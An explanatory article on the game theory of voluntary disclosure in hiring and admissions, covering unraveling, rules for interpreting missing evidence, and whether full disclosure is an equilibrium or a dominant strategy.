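# Full disclosure in competitive selection: why candidates reveal everything, and when they do not

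## What is competitive selection, and what can a candidate disclose?

In competitive selection, someone fills a limited number of places from a larger number of candidates and wants the best of them. Employers do this when they hire, colleges when they admit students, and public bodies when they award contracts. Candidates usually know things about themselves that the selector does not, and they decide how much to disclose. As Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, job seekers point to a prestigious degree and play down what flatters them less, and college applicants choose which recommendation letters to send and whether to submit an optional test score. Such an application can give a one-sided picture even if every item in it is true. Economists usually call the candidate the "sender" and the selector the "receiver" or "principal".

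Three candidates, Anna, Boris and Clara, compete for one post. Each has taken the same test and holds a certificate showing their score. Scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Anna has 80, Boris 55 and Clara 30. The selector wants the candidate with the highest score, knows that everyone holds a certificate, and breaks ties at random. The candidates care only about getting the post, and showing a certificate is free.

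A selector who saw no certificates would have to choose at random and would get a score of 50 on average. A selector who saw all three would average 75, the expected best of three such scores. The gap can be much wider. Banerjee and colleagues consider a field of N candidates, each of whom has quality 1 with probability 1/N and quality 0 otherwise. With ten candidates, a random choice picks a good one 10% of the time, while a fully informed selector gets a good one whenever the field contains one, which is about 65% of the time.

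### Three ways to tell a selector something

Anna could announce that she is the strongest applicant the selector will meet this year. Economists call this cheap talk. The claim takes no effort to make, and it proves nothing because Clara can make it just as easily.

She could instead show the certificate with the 80 on it. This is verifiable disclosure, in which a candidate can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes a sender who can share only true information but need not share all of it.

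A candidate could instead choose which test to take before sitting any, and agree that the selector will see the result whatever it is. This is commitment to a test, known in the literature as Bayesian persuasion. By choosing the test, the candidate chooses how informative the evidence will be. A pass/fail exam with a pass mark of 40 would let 60% of candidates through, and those who passed would have an average score of 70. With a pass mark of 90, only 10% would pass, and their average score would be 95.

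*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) fits cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and commitment to a test into one model. The sender publicly chooses a plan for what to reveal, then learns the facts and may privately revise the plan. The original plan determines the message with probability ρ, and otherwise the revised plan does. The model also specifies whether the sender can misreport or can only conceal. At ρ = 0 the original plan never takes effect, so the model reduces to cheap talk if misreporting is possible and to verifiable disclosure if it is not. At ρ = 1, with misreporting allowed, it becomes commitment to a test. Most of what follows concerns verifiable disclosure. Separate results address whether competition pushes candidates towards more revealing tests.

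Evidence is verifiable only if something keeps candidates from faking it, such as penalties for false reports or a rule that the evidence must come directly from its source. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) justifies assuming that evidence is verifiable by supposing large penalties for a sender whose report turns out to be untrue. According to College Board's *Sending Scores from SAT Weekend*, institutions generally require scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, to come directly from College Board, which runs it, and will not accept printouts from the student.

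A candidate may also have several pieces of evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, study a sender who holds N pieces of evidence and can show at most K. If N equals K, the sender can show everything and chooses only what to withhold. If N is larger, the sender can also choose which pieces fill the K places, as an applicant does who has ten possible referees and room for three. Similarly, a student who has taken the SAT several times may send only the scores from the best sitting, although some colleges ask for all of them. Anna, Boris and Clara have one certificate each, so they choose only whether to show it.

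### What a blank is worth

A candidate's *type* is its private quality, written as a number or a list of numbers. Anna's type is 80. A fuller description might list 80 for the test, 60 for experience and 90 for references, and she could show or hide each one.

*Silence* means not disclosing, as when Boris applies without his certificate. The selector doesn't know his score but must still compare him with Anna. An *imputation rule* determines what score the selector assigns to a silent candidate. The harshest is the lowest-possible rule, which assigns the lowest score anyone could have, here 0. The lowest-discloser rule assigns the lowest score among the candidates who did disclose. *A Statistical Market-Design Framework for Academic Job Markets* (Kaazempur-Mofrad, Dai and He, 2026) uses the lowest-discloser rule in a proposal for hiring statisticians. Applicants fill in one questionnaire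 about the kind of job they want and choose which departments may see it. A department that does not receive an applicant's answers assumes that the applicant fits it as badly as the worst-fitting applicant who did share theirs.

Colleges that make test scores optional often promise a gentler rule. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023), in *Test-Optional Admissions*, quote the University of Southern California's assurance that applicants who send no score will not be put at a disadvantage. On one reading, which they call "no adverse inference", the college replaces a missing score with the one it would expect from the rest of the file, and draws no conclusion from its absence. Our three candidates have nothing else in their files, so the expected score is 50. The table shows what each rule gives the only candidate to stay silent.

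| Imputation rule | Boris silent (true score 55) | Clara silent (true score 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-possible | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest-discloser | 30 | 55 |
| No adverse inference | 50 | 50 |

Boris loses by staying silent under every rule, while Clara loses only under the first. The lowest-discloser rule raises her score to 55, because when she withholds her certificate, the lowest one disclosed is Boris's. Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues defend the rule as fair because a silent candidate can never score higher than any candidate who discloses. That is true, and Clara's 55 only matches Boris's score, but it is still 25 points more than her certificate would have earned. The rule also assigns no score when nobody discloses.

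### Before or after seeing the score

A candidate may learn its own score before or after deciding whether to disclose. Economists call the decision "interim" if the candidate already knows its score and "ex ante" if it does not. Many later results hold in one case but not the other.

Suppose the selector assigns a score of 40 to every silent candidate. Candidates who know their scores will disclose only if they have more than 40, so Anna and Boris disclose and Clara does not. Dessein and colleagues base their model of admissions on this behaviour, with each student submitting a score only if it beats the one the college would impute. Candidates who do not yet know their scores cannot make this comparison. Anna and Clara then face the same 60% chance that the certificate will show more than 40, so they have no reason to choose differently from each other.

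How the selector should interpret a blank depends on whether the silent candidates knew their scores when they chose not to disclose. If they knew, the blanks come from candidates who scored below 40, whose average is 20. If they did not know, a blank is no evidence of a low score, and the silent candidates' average is still 50.

The SAT has both moments. Students who take it at a weekend can send their score to four institutions free of charge, and have until nine days after the test to name or change them. After that College Board charges a fee, which it waives for some students. For the sitting of 5 December 2026, College Board's *Assessments Calendar* (2026) for international students gives 18 December as the day on which they see their results. The free choice therefore closes on 14 December, four days before anybody knows a score. A student who would rather look first can do so and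 pay. (Students are never wholly in the dark, of course; they have practice tests and a memory of how the day went.)

The academic questionnaire is a less obvious case, since applicants know what they wrote. But Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues assume that applicants decide whether to share their answers without knowing how well those answers match any particular department. In the models of Ali and colleagues and Kartik and colleagues, by contrast, the sender learns the private information first and then chooses what to show.

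Deciding whether to disclose a score before knowing it resembles committing to a test, provided that the candidate cannot reverse the decision. But the candidate has far fewer options, because they can only release the whole score or none of it and cannot design a pass mark.

### Equilibrium and dominance

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no one can gain by changing only their own strategy and the beliefs fit the strategies. Suppose that all three candidates stay silent and the selector, taking each to be worth 50, draws lots. Anna has a one in three chance of getting the post, but she would get it for certain if she alone showed her 80, so everyone staying silent is not an equilibrium. In the earlier example, the selector assumes that silent candidates are worth 40 while everyone below 40 stays silent. The true average of that group is 20, so the selector's belief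 does not fit the candidates' strategies, and this is not an equilibrium either. Beliefs must also be consistent with the evidence, so once Anna has shown an 80, the selector cannot go on thinking that she might be a 60.

A *weakly dominant strategy* is one that is never worse than any alternative, whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Suppose the test board offers a bonus exercise that adds 5 points and cannot subtract any, which would take Boris from 55 to 60. He loses either way if his best rival has 80 and wins either way if his best rival has 30, but the exercise wins him the post if his best rival has 58. He should do it, and he doesn't need to consider Anna or Clara to decide.

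In equilibrium, each candidate's strategy need only be a best reply to what the others are actually doing, and it may be a poor reply if they do something else. For example, driving on the right is an equilibrium in France, but it is a good idea only as long as other drivers do it too.

One random quantity has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely as the other to exceed that threshold. For example, a single score drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 dominates the lower of two independent scores drawn the same way. The single score exceeds a threshold t with probability 1 − t/100. The lower of the two exceeds t only if both do, which has the smaller or equal probability (1 − t/100)².

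| Threshold | One score exceeds it | The lower of two scores exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 64% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 80 | 20% | 4% |

The single score is more likely than the lower of two to exceed any threshold between 0 and 100, so it dominates. Its average is 50, compared with 33⅓ for the lower of two. Anyone whose reward never falls as the score rises therefore does at least as well on average with the single score.

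Stochastic dominance compares probabilities before anyone has seen the scores, so individual cases can go the other way. Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara each draw a score independently from the same distribution. Anna's score stochastically dominates the lower of the other two, yet one time in three hers is the lowest of all. A weakly dominant strategy, by contrast, does at least as well as any alternative in every case.

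### The two claims

One claim is that *everyone discloses in equilibrium*. In the classical models, as Ali and colleagues summarise them, the sender voluntarily reveals everything in the only equilibrium outcome. This reasoning is called unraveling, because the best of the silent candidates keep disclosing until anyone still silent is taken to be the worst type. In the example, this would mean that Anna, Boris and Clara all hand in their certificates, including Clara's 30, even though no rule requires it.

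The stronger claim is that disclosing is *dominant*, meaning that it is each candidate's best choice whatever the others do. Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues prove a version of this for their questionnaire, in which sharing the answers with every department gives an applicant an expected payoff at least as high as sharing them with some departments or none. They call this dominance "in expectation" because it holds on average over the fit scores the applicant has not yet seen. Their proof covers the lowest-discloser rule when applicants decide before knowing how well they fit and fit scores behave as independent draws from one common distribution.

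If disclosure is only an equilibrium, Boris's reason for handing in the 55 depends on what he expects Anna and Clara to do and how he thinks the selector will interpret a blank. If disclosure is dominant, he can ignore what Anna and Clara do.

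## Why would every candidate reveal what it could hide?

Once Anna, Boris and others like them have handed in their certificates, a candidate who hands in nothing is probably weak. Clara therefore hands in her 30, because she would rather be judged as a 30 than be grouped with those who hand in nothing.

### Where the argument came from

Stiglitz (1975) briefly gives an early version of the argument in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*. When employers cannot tell good workers from bad, they pay everyone the average of what they produce. Suppose the ablest worker can prove their ability at almost no cost. That worker gets a higher wage, and employers now pay everyone else the average of a slightly weaker group. The ablest of those remaining then has a reason to offer proof, and so on down to the least able worker, whom employers can recognise without proof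 because everyone else has supplied it. Stiglitz called this the "Walras Law of screening information", after the rule in economics that if every market but one is in balance, the last must be too.

In a "lemons" market, named after the slang for a bad used car, buyers cannot judge quality and will pay only for the average. Owners of good cars find that price too low and leave, which lowers the average further. In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) asked what happens if these owners can have their quality certified instead of leaving. Using examples from the labour market, Viscusi described a process that "unravels from the top down".

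Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied takeover bids under a law that makes the bidder state its purpose in buying a company's shares. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalised their result to a seller who knows more than the buyer, and asked whether the law needs to do more than forbid lying. With many competing sellers, Grossman thought the answer fairly obvious, since any good seller would disclose to distinguish itself from bad ones. A monopolist selling a new product to customers it will never meet again has strong reason to mislead, but even this seller reveals everything if its statements cost nothing to make or check. The argument therefore doesn't depend on competition, and a lone applicant whose salary depends on the employer's opinion would disclose for the same reason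 as Clara.

Milgrom's main aim in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) was to define in general terms when one piece of news is better than another. The part now widely cited is the third of four illustrations, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport. Milgrom called this a persuasion game and proved that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. In a footnote, Milgrom credits an earlier draft of Grossman's paper with essentially the same argument, and Grossman's published version cites a draft of Milgrom's.

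### The argument in numbers

Scores are again evenly spread from 0 to 100, and the selector begins by reading a blank as 50, the average. Anyone with more than 50 does better by showing the certificate. The blanks now come only from people with 50 or less, who average 25. A selector who realizes this will read a blank as 25, and then everyone above 25 wants to disclose.

| The selector reads a blank as | Candidates who now disclose | Average of those still silent |
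|---|---|---|
| 50 | above 50 | 25 |
| 25 | above 25 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | above 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | above 6.25 | 3.13 |

Anna and Boris disclose at the first reading and Clara at the second. Someone with a score of 1 stays silent until the seventh, when a blank is read as a score of about 0.8. No reading above 0 can last, because the candidates who stay silent under it have an average score of only half that reading.

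The rounds of reasoning take place in the participants' heads, and one can skip them by finding the point where the process would stop. In the lecture slides *Communication games between managers and market*, Jiang does this for a manager selling a firm. Suppose everyone below some cutoff c stays silent. A blank is then worth the average score below c. A candidate exactly at c must be indifferent between showing the certificate and leaving it out, so c must equal that average. With evenly spread scores, the average is c/2, which equals c only if c is 0. Under other distributions the cutoff is also the lowest score, since the average of a group is always below its highest score unless all its scores are the same.

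The distribution does affect how long the chain is. Suppose scores bunch near the top, so that the chance of scoring below x is (x/100)⁹. The average score below any cutoff c is then 0.9c. The selector first treats a blank as 90, then as 81, then as 72.9, and Clara wants to show her 30 only at the twelfth step. In theory the outcome is the same, but in practice the selector must think a dozen steps ahead to reach a conclusion that took two steps when the scores were evenly spread.

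### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many types, t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, each with positive probability, and that a higher estimate of a candidate's type always improves the candidate's prospects. Suppose also that in some equilibrium a type better than t₁ stays silent at least some of the time, and let tₖ be the best such type.

If a worse type sometimes stays silent too, the selector values a blank at an average that includes the worse type. That average is below tₖ, so a candidate of type tₖ would gain by showing its evidence. If tₖ is the only type that ever stays silent, the selector correctly values a blank at tₖ. But then a candidate of type t₁, who has been disclosing, would gain by leaving its evidence out. In both cases some candidate would gain by changing strategy, so this is not an equilibrium.

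The proof is incomplete unless it also rules out the second possibility. If only strong candidates kept quiet, silence would be a mark of strength, and weak candidates would keep quiet too.

The lowest type, t₁, may disclose or stay silent. Its silence still reveals its type, because every higher type discloses. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) uses a game with five equally likely types, the numbers 1 to 5. If the selector assumes a silent candidate is a 3, types 4 and 5 disclose. The remaining types, 1, 2 and 3, average 2, so 3 discloses too. Types 1 and 2 average 1.5, so 2 discloses, and the selector can infer that a silent candidate is a 1.

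Milgrom reaches the same result without looking for the best silent type. Every candidate can prove its type exactly, so in equilibrium no candidate is estimated below its true type, since it would prove its type instead. If the selector's beliefs fit the candidates' strategies, the estimates must also be right on average. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average must all be exact. In the five-type game the true average is 3, so if type 1 passed for 1.5, some other type would be estimated below its true number, and that type would do better by proving it.

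This version also covers candidates who make vague statements, such as "above 50" or "in the top third", instead of staying silent.

### Reading the worst into a blank

Now suppose that everyone is disclosing. Whether anyone would gain by stopping depends on how the selector would read a blank. Since nobody submits one, the selector can't base that reading on observation. If the selector would read a blank as 10, a candidate with 5 would hide. Only a reading of 0 keeps everybody disclosing, so the lowest-possible rule applies again, this time as a belief the selector reaches on its own.

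Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". Grossman illustrates it with a seller of apples, whose boxes each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabeled, and any label must be true but can be vague. A buyer who sees "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The buyer should also conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. Likewise, if Boris writes that he scored "above 50", the selector should treat him as barely above 50, so he does better to write his exact score, 55.

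Grossman insists that buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller. They need only ask who would gain by saying so little. Other researchers have tested this strong claim in the laboratory.

Full disclosure is not the only equilibrium if equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Milgrom describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. Jin and colleagues give a more hostile example, in which the receiver makes the lowest possible guess about anyone who does report. In hiring, this would be a selector who announces that any application with a certificate will be rejected. Every candidate then leaves the certificate out, and the selector chooses by lot. The selector loses nothing by making the threat because nobody tests it.

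But the threat is not credible, because the selector would want to hire Anna if she sent in her 80 anyway. Economists rule out such threats by requiring a *sequential equilibrium*, in which the selector acts in its own interest after any evidence, including evidence that nobody was supposed to send. Milgrom's theorem is that in every sequential equilibrium of the sales game, the buyer learns everything relevant that the salesman knows.

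### What the argument assumes

Jiang names two conditions for the result: the market knows that the sender always has information, and disclosure is free. The proofs use five more conditions.

1. Every candidate has evidence, and the selector knows it. Otherwise a blank might come from somebody with nothing to show. Milgrom goes as far as to assume that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

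2. Disclosure is free. With a fee, a candidate whose score is only just better than the reading of a blank would keep the money.

3. Proof can be exact, meaning that each type can show something no other type could show. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, calls this "full" verifiability, and speaks of "partial" verifiability when everything that one type can show is also open to another. Anna's certificate is exact. A pass/fail exam would lump her together with everyone else who passed. Imperfect tests are a matter of dispute. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that they prevent full separation of good from bad, and *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* answers that full separation is still possible once the model includes the buyers' decision whether to buy. The selector also needs room for all the evidence. In a variant of Milgrom's game the buyer can take in only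 some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one on display. The buyer is as suspicious as before but learns less.

4. All agree that more is better. Every candidate wants the selector to think as highly of it as possible, and everyone ranks the types in the same order.

5. The selector responds to small changes in belief. In Milgrom's game the buyer chooses a quantity and buys a little more whenever the product seems a little better. With a single post to fill, uncertainty about rivals can do the same job. Suppose Boris faces two rivals who both disclose. If the selector takes him for a 50, he wins 25% of the time, and if he proves his 55 he wins about 30% of the time. A selector who admits everyone above a fixed bar is different, since a candidate who is already safely over it gains nothing by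 proving more.

6. The selector draws the inference. If the selector goes on reading blanks as 50 whatever happens, the chain stops after one step, with half the candidates disclosing and the other half hiding.

7. Candidates decide after learning their type, and nothing binds them beforehand. The chain begins with people who know that they are better than average. Stiglitz notes that workers who are unsure of their ability, and who greatly dislike risk, may prefer an average wage to the chance of a label that puts them below average. A candidate who had promised before the test to stay silent would also be unable to break ranks on scoring 80.

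Even when all seven hold, the proof establishes only that everyone discloses in equilibrium, not that disclosure is dominant.

### When no type is the worst to be taken for

The fourth assumption can be weakened. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) studies when people who hold proof will share all their information before a decision. It allows for several informed parties, who make public announcements, and its applications include committees that deliberate before voting and types with more than one dimension.

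Every message has a set of types that could have sent it. A blank could come from anyone, and "above 50" from anyone above 50. A member of the set is a *worst-case type* if no other member would gain by passing for it. If candidates can prove their exact type and every such set contains a worst-case type, full disclosure is an equilibrium. The selector attributes any vague message to the worst-case type in its set, so no candidate gains by being vague. This result from Hagenbach and colleagues extends the apple buyer's suspicion to cases with no obvious lowest type. In such cases, the decision maker fills each gap in an expert's account with whatever assumption leads to a decision the expert would dislike.

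The worst-case type is the lowest one in the set if more is better, but it can be a different one otherwise. Suppose a firm is filling a junior post and worries that an overqualified recruit will soon leave. It wants a qualification level as close to 50 as possible, and candidates, who all want the job, may have 20, 50 or 90. The 90 is furthest from the target, so no other candidate wants to be taken for a 90, and the firm can read a blank as 90. The candidates with 20 and 50 then disclose, and the one with 90 loses nothing by disclosing too. Similarly, "at most 50" could come from the 20 or the 50, and the firm reads it as 20. Everyone still agrees on which impression is the worst to give, which is enough for full disclosure even though more is no longer better.

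Now suppose a firm with offices in Paris and Rome hires trainees who speak either French or Italian but not both. It expects equal numbers of each and wants the French speakers in Paris and the Italian speakers in Rome, but the trainees all want to live abroad. Each has a language certificate and may choose not to show it.

If all the trainees are expected to disclose, some trainee can always gain by hiding the certificate. An Italian speaker can get to Paris this way if the firm assumes that anyone without a certificate speaks French, and a French speaker can get to Rome if it assumes Italian. If the firm tosses a coin instead, both types gain by hiding, since a trainee who discloses never gets the preferred city and one who hides gets it half the time. So full disclosure is not an equilibrium, whatever the firm believes about trainees who show no certificate. It is an equilibrium for every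 trainee to stay silent and the firm to toss a coin, because a trainee who disclosed would be sent to the city whose language they speak, which is not the one they want.

A pair of types has no worst-case type if each would like to pass for the other. Any larger finite set without a worst-case type must also contain such a cycle, though it may be longer. For each type in the set, some other type would like to pass for it, so if we keep moving from a type to one that would like to pass for it, we must eventually return to a type we have already reached.

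The condition applies to equilibria in which the selector attributes an unexpected message to a single type, which Hagenbach and colleagues call "extremal beliefs". Uncertainty about the type can sometimes sustain full disclosure when suspicion of a single type cannot. Suppose the firm may also leave a place empty, and values a well-placed trainee at 1, a misplaced one at 0 and an empty place at 0.6. If it thinks a blank is equally likely to be French or Italian, it expects 0.5 from a guess and so turns the applicant down. If trainees would rather work in the wrong city than have no job, they all send their certificates.

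An equilibrium with full disclosure may also exist but be implausible. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) give the example of an incumbent politician who learns whether circumstances favour a left-wing or a right-wing challenger, and who can prove it to a voter or say nothing. The two cases are equally likely. The voter gets 1 from electing the favoured challenger, 0 from electing the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. She elects the favoured challenger if she knows which one it is, and keeps the incumbent if she thinks the two cases are equally likely. The incumbent therefore wants to say nothing in either case.

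Full disclosure is nevertheless an equilibrium. If the voter treats silence as near-certain proof that, say, the left-wing challenger is the better choice, then a silent incumbent loses anyway and might as well tell the truth. Gieczewski and Titova object that both types of incumbent have the same reason to keep quiet, so the voter has no grounds for reading silence as a sign of either. They propose testing an equilibrium by asking whether some group of types could announce a joint change of strategy that only they are able and willing to join, and gain by it once the voter interprets it correctly. Both types of incumbent could announce that they will always be silent, and both would gain, so the full-disclosure equilibrium fails the test.

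Clara cannot make the same objection to the selector. If she proposed that all candidates withhold their certificates and count as 50, Anna and Boris would refuse. Since everyone above 50 would refuse, the selector would have good reason to think less of those who agreed.

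## Is full disclosure a dominant strategy or only an equilibrium?

Clara discloses her score of 30 because she expects the selector to treat a missing certificate as a score of 0. If she expected it to count as 50, the average of all candidates, she would leave the certificate out and gain 20 points. Disclosure is therefore not a dominant strategy, because her best choice depends on how she expects the selector to interpret a missing certificate, even when her score and rivals stay the same. The unraveling argument establishes which interpretation can last in equilibrium, and disclosure is Clara's best reply to that interpretation.

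### A best move that depends on the others

*Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) uses a labour-market game that makes the dependence easy to calculate. Six workers have productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200, and everyone knows the list. Workers who disclose earn their own productivity, and silent workers each earn the average productivity of the silent group. The sums below omit the experiment's fee for disclosing.

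If the other five workers stay silent, the worker with 448 earns 483 by staying silent too, and so should not disclose. If only the best worker discloses, the remaining five average 458, and this worker is still better off silent. If the best two disclose, the remaining four average 427, and this worker should disclose.

Only the best and worst workers have a choice that is best whatever the others do. The best worker never loses by disclosing, because the average of the silent workers cannot exceed 607. The worst never loses by staying silent, because that average cannot fall below 200, and it gains whenever anyone else is silent. Even the worker with 582 would do better to hide if the only other silent worker were the one with 607, since each would then earn 594.5. In equilibrium, however, the top five all disclose, so the sixth is identified whether or not it does.

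Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, establish a result between dominance and equilibrium. They derive unraveling by deleting weakly dominated strategies in rounds, each time checking for dominance only among the strategies that remain. In their simplest game, a seller's product has quality 2 or 3. The seller may state the quality exactly or say "2 or 3". The buyer wants two units if the quality is 2 and three if it is 3.

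1. A buyer who sees proof of the quality buys exactly that many units.
2. A seller with quality 3 therefore proves it, because a buyer who hears "2 or 3" might buy only two units.
3. A buyer who hears "2 or 3" therefore concludes that the quality is 2.

With four quality levels, the same procedure takes seven rounds. Each round depends on the other side having completed the previous one, whereas a candidate with a dominant strategy doesn't need to consider anyone else's reasoning. The procedure also requires everyone to know what could be disclosed. In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019) find that unraveling may fail without this awareness. A buyer who has never thought of a possible defect will not wonder why the seller doesn't mention it.

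### Binding the selector to the lowest score

Suppose the selector publicly commits, before candidates decide what to disclose, to counting every blank as the lowest possible score. Disclosure is free, and candidates care only about being selected and choose without seeing one another's choices.

Suppose the selector assigns a candidate their true score t if they disclose it and the lowest possible score L if they stay silent. Let p(a, r) be the candidate's chance of selection when the selector assigns them the score a and their rivals the list of scores r. If p(a, r) never falls when a rises and r stays the same, then disclosing is never worse than staying silent, whatever t is and whatever the rivals do.

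The proof takes the rivals' choices as fixed. The selector assigns each rival either the score it showed or L, and this candidate's choice affects neither, so r is the same whether or not the candidate discloses. Its chance of selection is p(t, r) if it discloses and p(L, r) if it doesn't. Since t is at least L, p(t, r) is at least p(L, r).

The proof does not assume that candidates' scores are independent. Anna and Boris may have had the same tutor, for example, so that a high score for one makes a high score for the other more likely. Nobody needs to know how scores are distributed, and Clara does not need to predict whether her rivals will disclose, hide or choose at random. Because the inequality holds for every possible score, it also holds on average for a candidate who must choose before seeing her score. The inequality can fail under the lowest-discloser rule, though, because a silent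 candidate's true score may be below the score the rule assigns her, as Clara's was.

The argument extends to candidates with several pieces of evidence. If the selector assumes the lowest possible value for each withheld item, and a higher value on any item never hurts a candidate, then revealing a withheld item never lowers the candidate's chances. Since a candidate can get from any partial disclosure to full disclosure by adding one item at a time, full disclosure is at least as good as any partial disclosure.

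The assumption about p rules out some selectors. Under this rule, the firm that wanted a qualification level close to 50 would read a blank as 20, the lowest level on offer. Because 20 is 30 away from the firm's target and 90 is 40 away, a candidate with 90 would rather send nothing.

### Why the number has to be the lowest

The proof works in much the same way if the selector commits to some other number. If a blank always counts as 50, candidates above 50 do better to disclose and those below 50 do better to hide, again whatever their rivals do. The commitment gives candidates a dominant strategy, and setting the number at or below the lowest possible score makes that strategy disclosure for everyone.

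The table shows Clara's best move under three ways the selector might interpret a blank. Under the equilibrium interpretation, the selector assigns a silent candidate the average score of the candidates it expects to be silent.

| Reading of a blank | If other candidates usually disclose | If other candidates usually stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Always the population average | Hide (50 beats 30) | Hide (50 beats 30) |
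| Equilibrium inference | Disclose (30 beats 0) | Hide (50 beats 30) |
| Always the lowest possible score | Disclose (30 beats 0) | Disclose (30 beats 0) |

A selector that fills gaps with averages can make much worse decisions when candidates choose what to withhold. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, using credit-approval records from four countries, balanced so that guessing would be right about half the time. They deleted a fifth of the entries at random, to imitate innocent gaps, and trained a standard statistical model that replaced each missing entry with the average or most common value. They then compared applicants who reported everything they had with simulated applicants who withheld whichever entries they needed to hide to be accepted.

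| Records | Accuracy, full reporting | Accuracy, strategic withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.2% | 70.1% |
| Germany | 66.3% | 52.3% |
| Poland | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Taiwan | 65.7% | 50.1% |

In three of the four cases the model ended up little better than a coin toss. The loss of accuracy depends on whether the value substituted for a hidden item favors the applicant. With only four items from the Australian records, accuracy barely moved, from 79.6% to 79.1%, because the substituted values counted against the applicant, so hiding seldom helped.

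### When disclosing gains nothing

A candidate with the lowest possible score gets the same result whether or not it discloses, since its certificate and a blank both count as 0. For everyone else, the gain from disclosing depends on what the rivals do. Suppose the highest assigned score wins and ties go to a lottery. If Anna and Clara are both silent, Boris wins for certain by showing his 55 and has a one in three chance if he hides it. If Clara shows her 30 and Anna is silent, he wins by showing and loses by hiding. If Anna shows her 80, he loses either way, so disclosure is only weakly dominant for him.

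Some candidates always get the same result whether they disclose or not. An insider whom the selector will appoint regardless of the scores gains nothing from showing a certificate, and neither does an applicant who lacks a compulsory licence. With a fixed admission bar of 40, Clara fails whether or not she shows her 30, while Anna and Boris need to show their certificates to get in.

Even under a binding rule, some candidates may stay silent because disclosure wouldn't change their outcome. If everyone knows that Anna has 80 and will show it, Boris and Clara lose nothing by withholding their certificates, and the selector still chooses the best candidate. If the candidates don't know one another's scores, silence lowers their chance of winning. Clara beats two disclosing rivals with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, if she discloses, and has no chance if she stays silent.

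### Best on average or best in every case

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, consider a dean with one job slot that several departments want, each with evidence about the person it would hire. They call a selection rule "dominant strategy incentive compatible" if honesty and full evidence are each department's best choice on average, whatever strategies the others follow. A rule is "robustly" incentive compatible if a department would still make that choice knowing the others' private information and everything they were going to submit. The lowest-possible rule meets this stricter standard because the proof holds for every list r.

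An example in Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's *Supplement to "Mechanisms with Evidence"* (2019) separates the two tests. The scores here are invented. A candidate has 10, 50 or 90, and only the candidate with 50 has a certificate. The rival has 40 or 60 and always shows it. Scores are correlated, so a candidate without a certificate almost certainly has 10 if the rival has 40, and 90 if the rival has 60. The selector may use this correlation, and so prefers a rival with 40 to a candidate who shows nothing, but prefers a candidate who shows nothing to a rival with 60.

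For the candidate with 50, disclosing is the best move on average but not against every rival. The rival has 40 three times out of four, so the candidate wins 75% of the time by disclosing and 25% by hiding. But if it learned that the rival had 60, it would hide and be taken for a 90.

If the selector had to read every blank as 10, the candidate with 50 would have no reason to hide their score, whichever rival they faced. But the selector would also reject every candidate with 90, because those candidates cannot prove their score and a 10 loses to either rival.

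### Why the rule must be binding

When everyone has a certificate and shows it, reading a blank as 0 does no harm, since there are no blanks. But a strong candidate may have an innocent reason for being silent. Suppose a fourth applicant, Diana, has outstanding references but has lost her certificate. A selector who is free to make an exception for her will want to. Once candidates expect such exceptions, a blank no longer counts as 0, and anyone with good references and a poor score has a reason to claim that they lost their certificate too.

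*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) gives a numerical example of a similar case. A dean wants to pay a professor as close as possible to what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove they are worth 90, and a quarter hold evidence, such as a rejected paper, that they are worth only 30.

Suppose the dean says that silent professors will be paid 30, the lowest value. Nobody then gains by hiding evidence, so only professors without evidence stay silent. They are worth 60, so a dean who is free to choose will want to pay them 60. But if the dean does, the professors worth 30 will hide their evidence and join them. The salary for silence settles at 50, the average value of the professors with no evidence and those with bad evidence. Only a binding rule could keep it at 30.

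The dean would also regret making such a rule. If the dean's loss is the square of the gap between salary and value, paying 30 for silence gives an average loss of 450, because half of all professors get 30 less than they are worth. Paying 50 gives an average loss of 150. Hart and colleagues prove that in a broad class of such games no policy announced in advance does better than the equilibrium, provided people tell the whole truth when they lose nothing by doing so.

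Ben-Porath and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for candidates competing for a place. If the candidates' types are independent, some equilibrium gives the selector as much as the best binding rule would. The selector would like to pick out the silent candidates who are better than the silent average, but they have no evidence to show. It would also like to identify those who are worse, but they will reveal themselves only for a better chance of selection, and the selector wants to give them a worse one.

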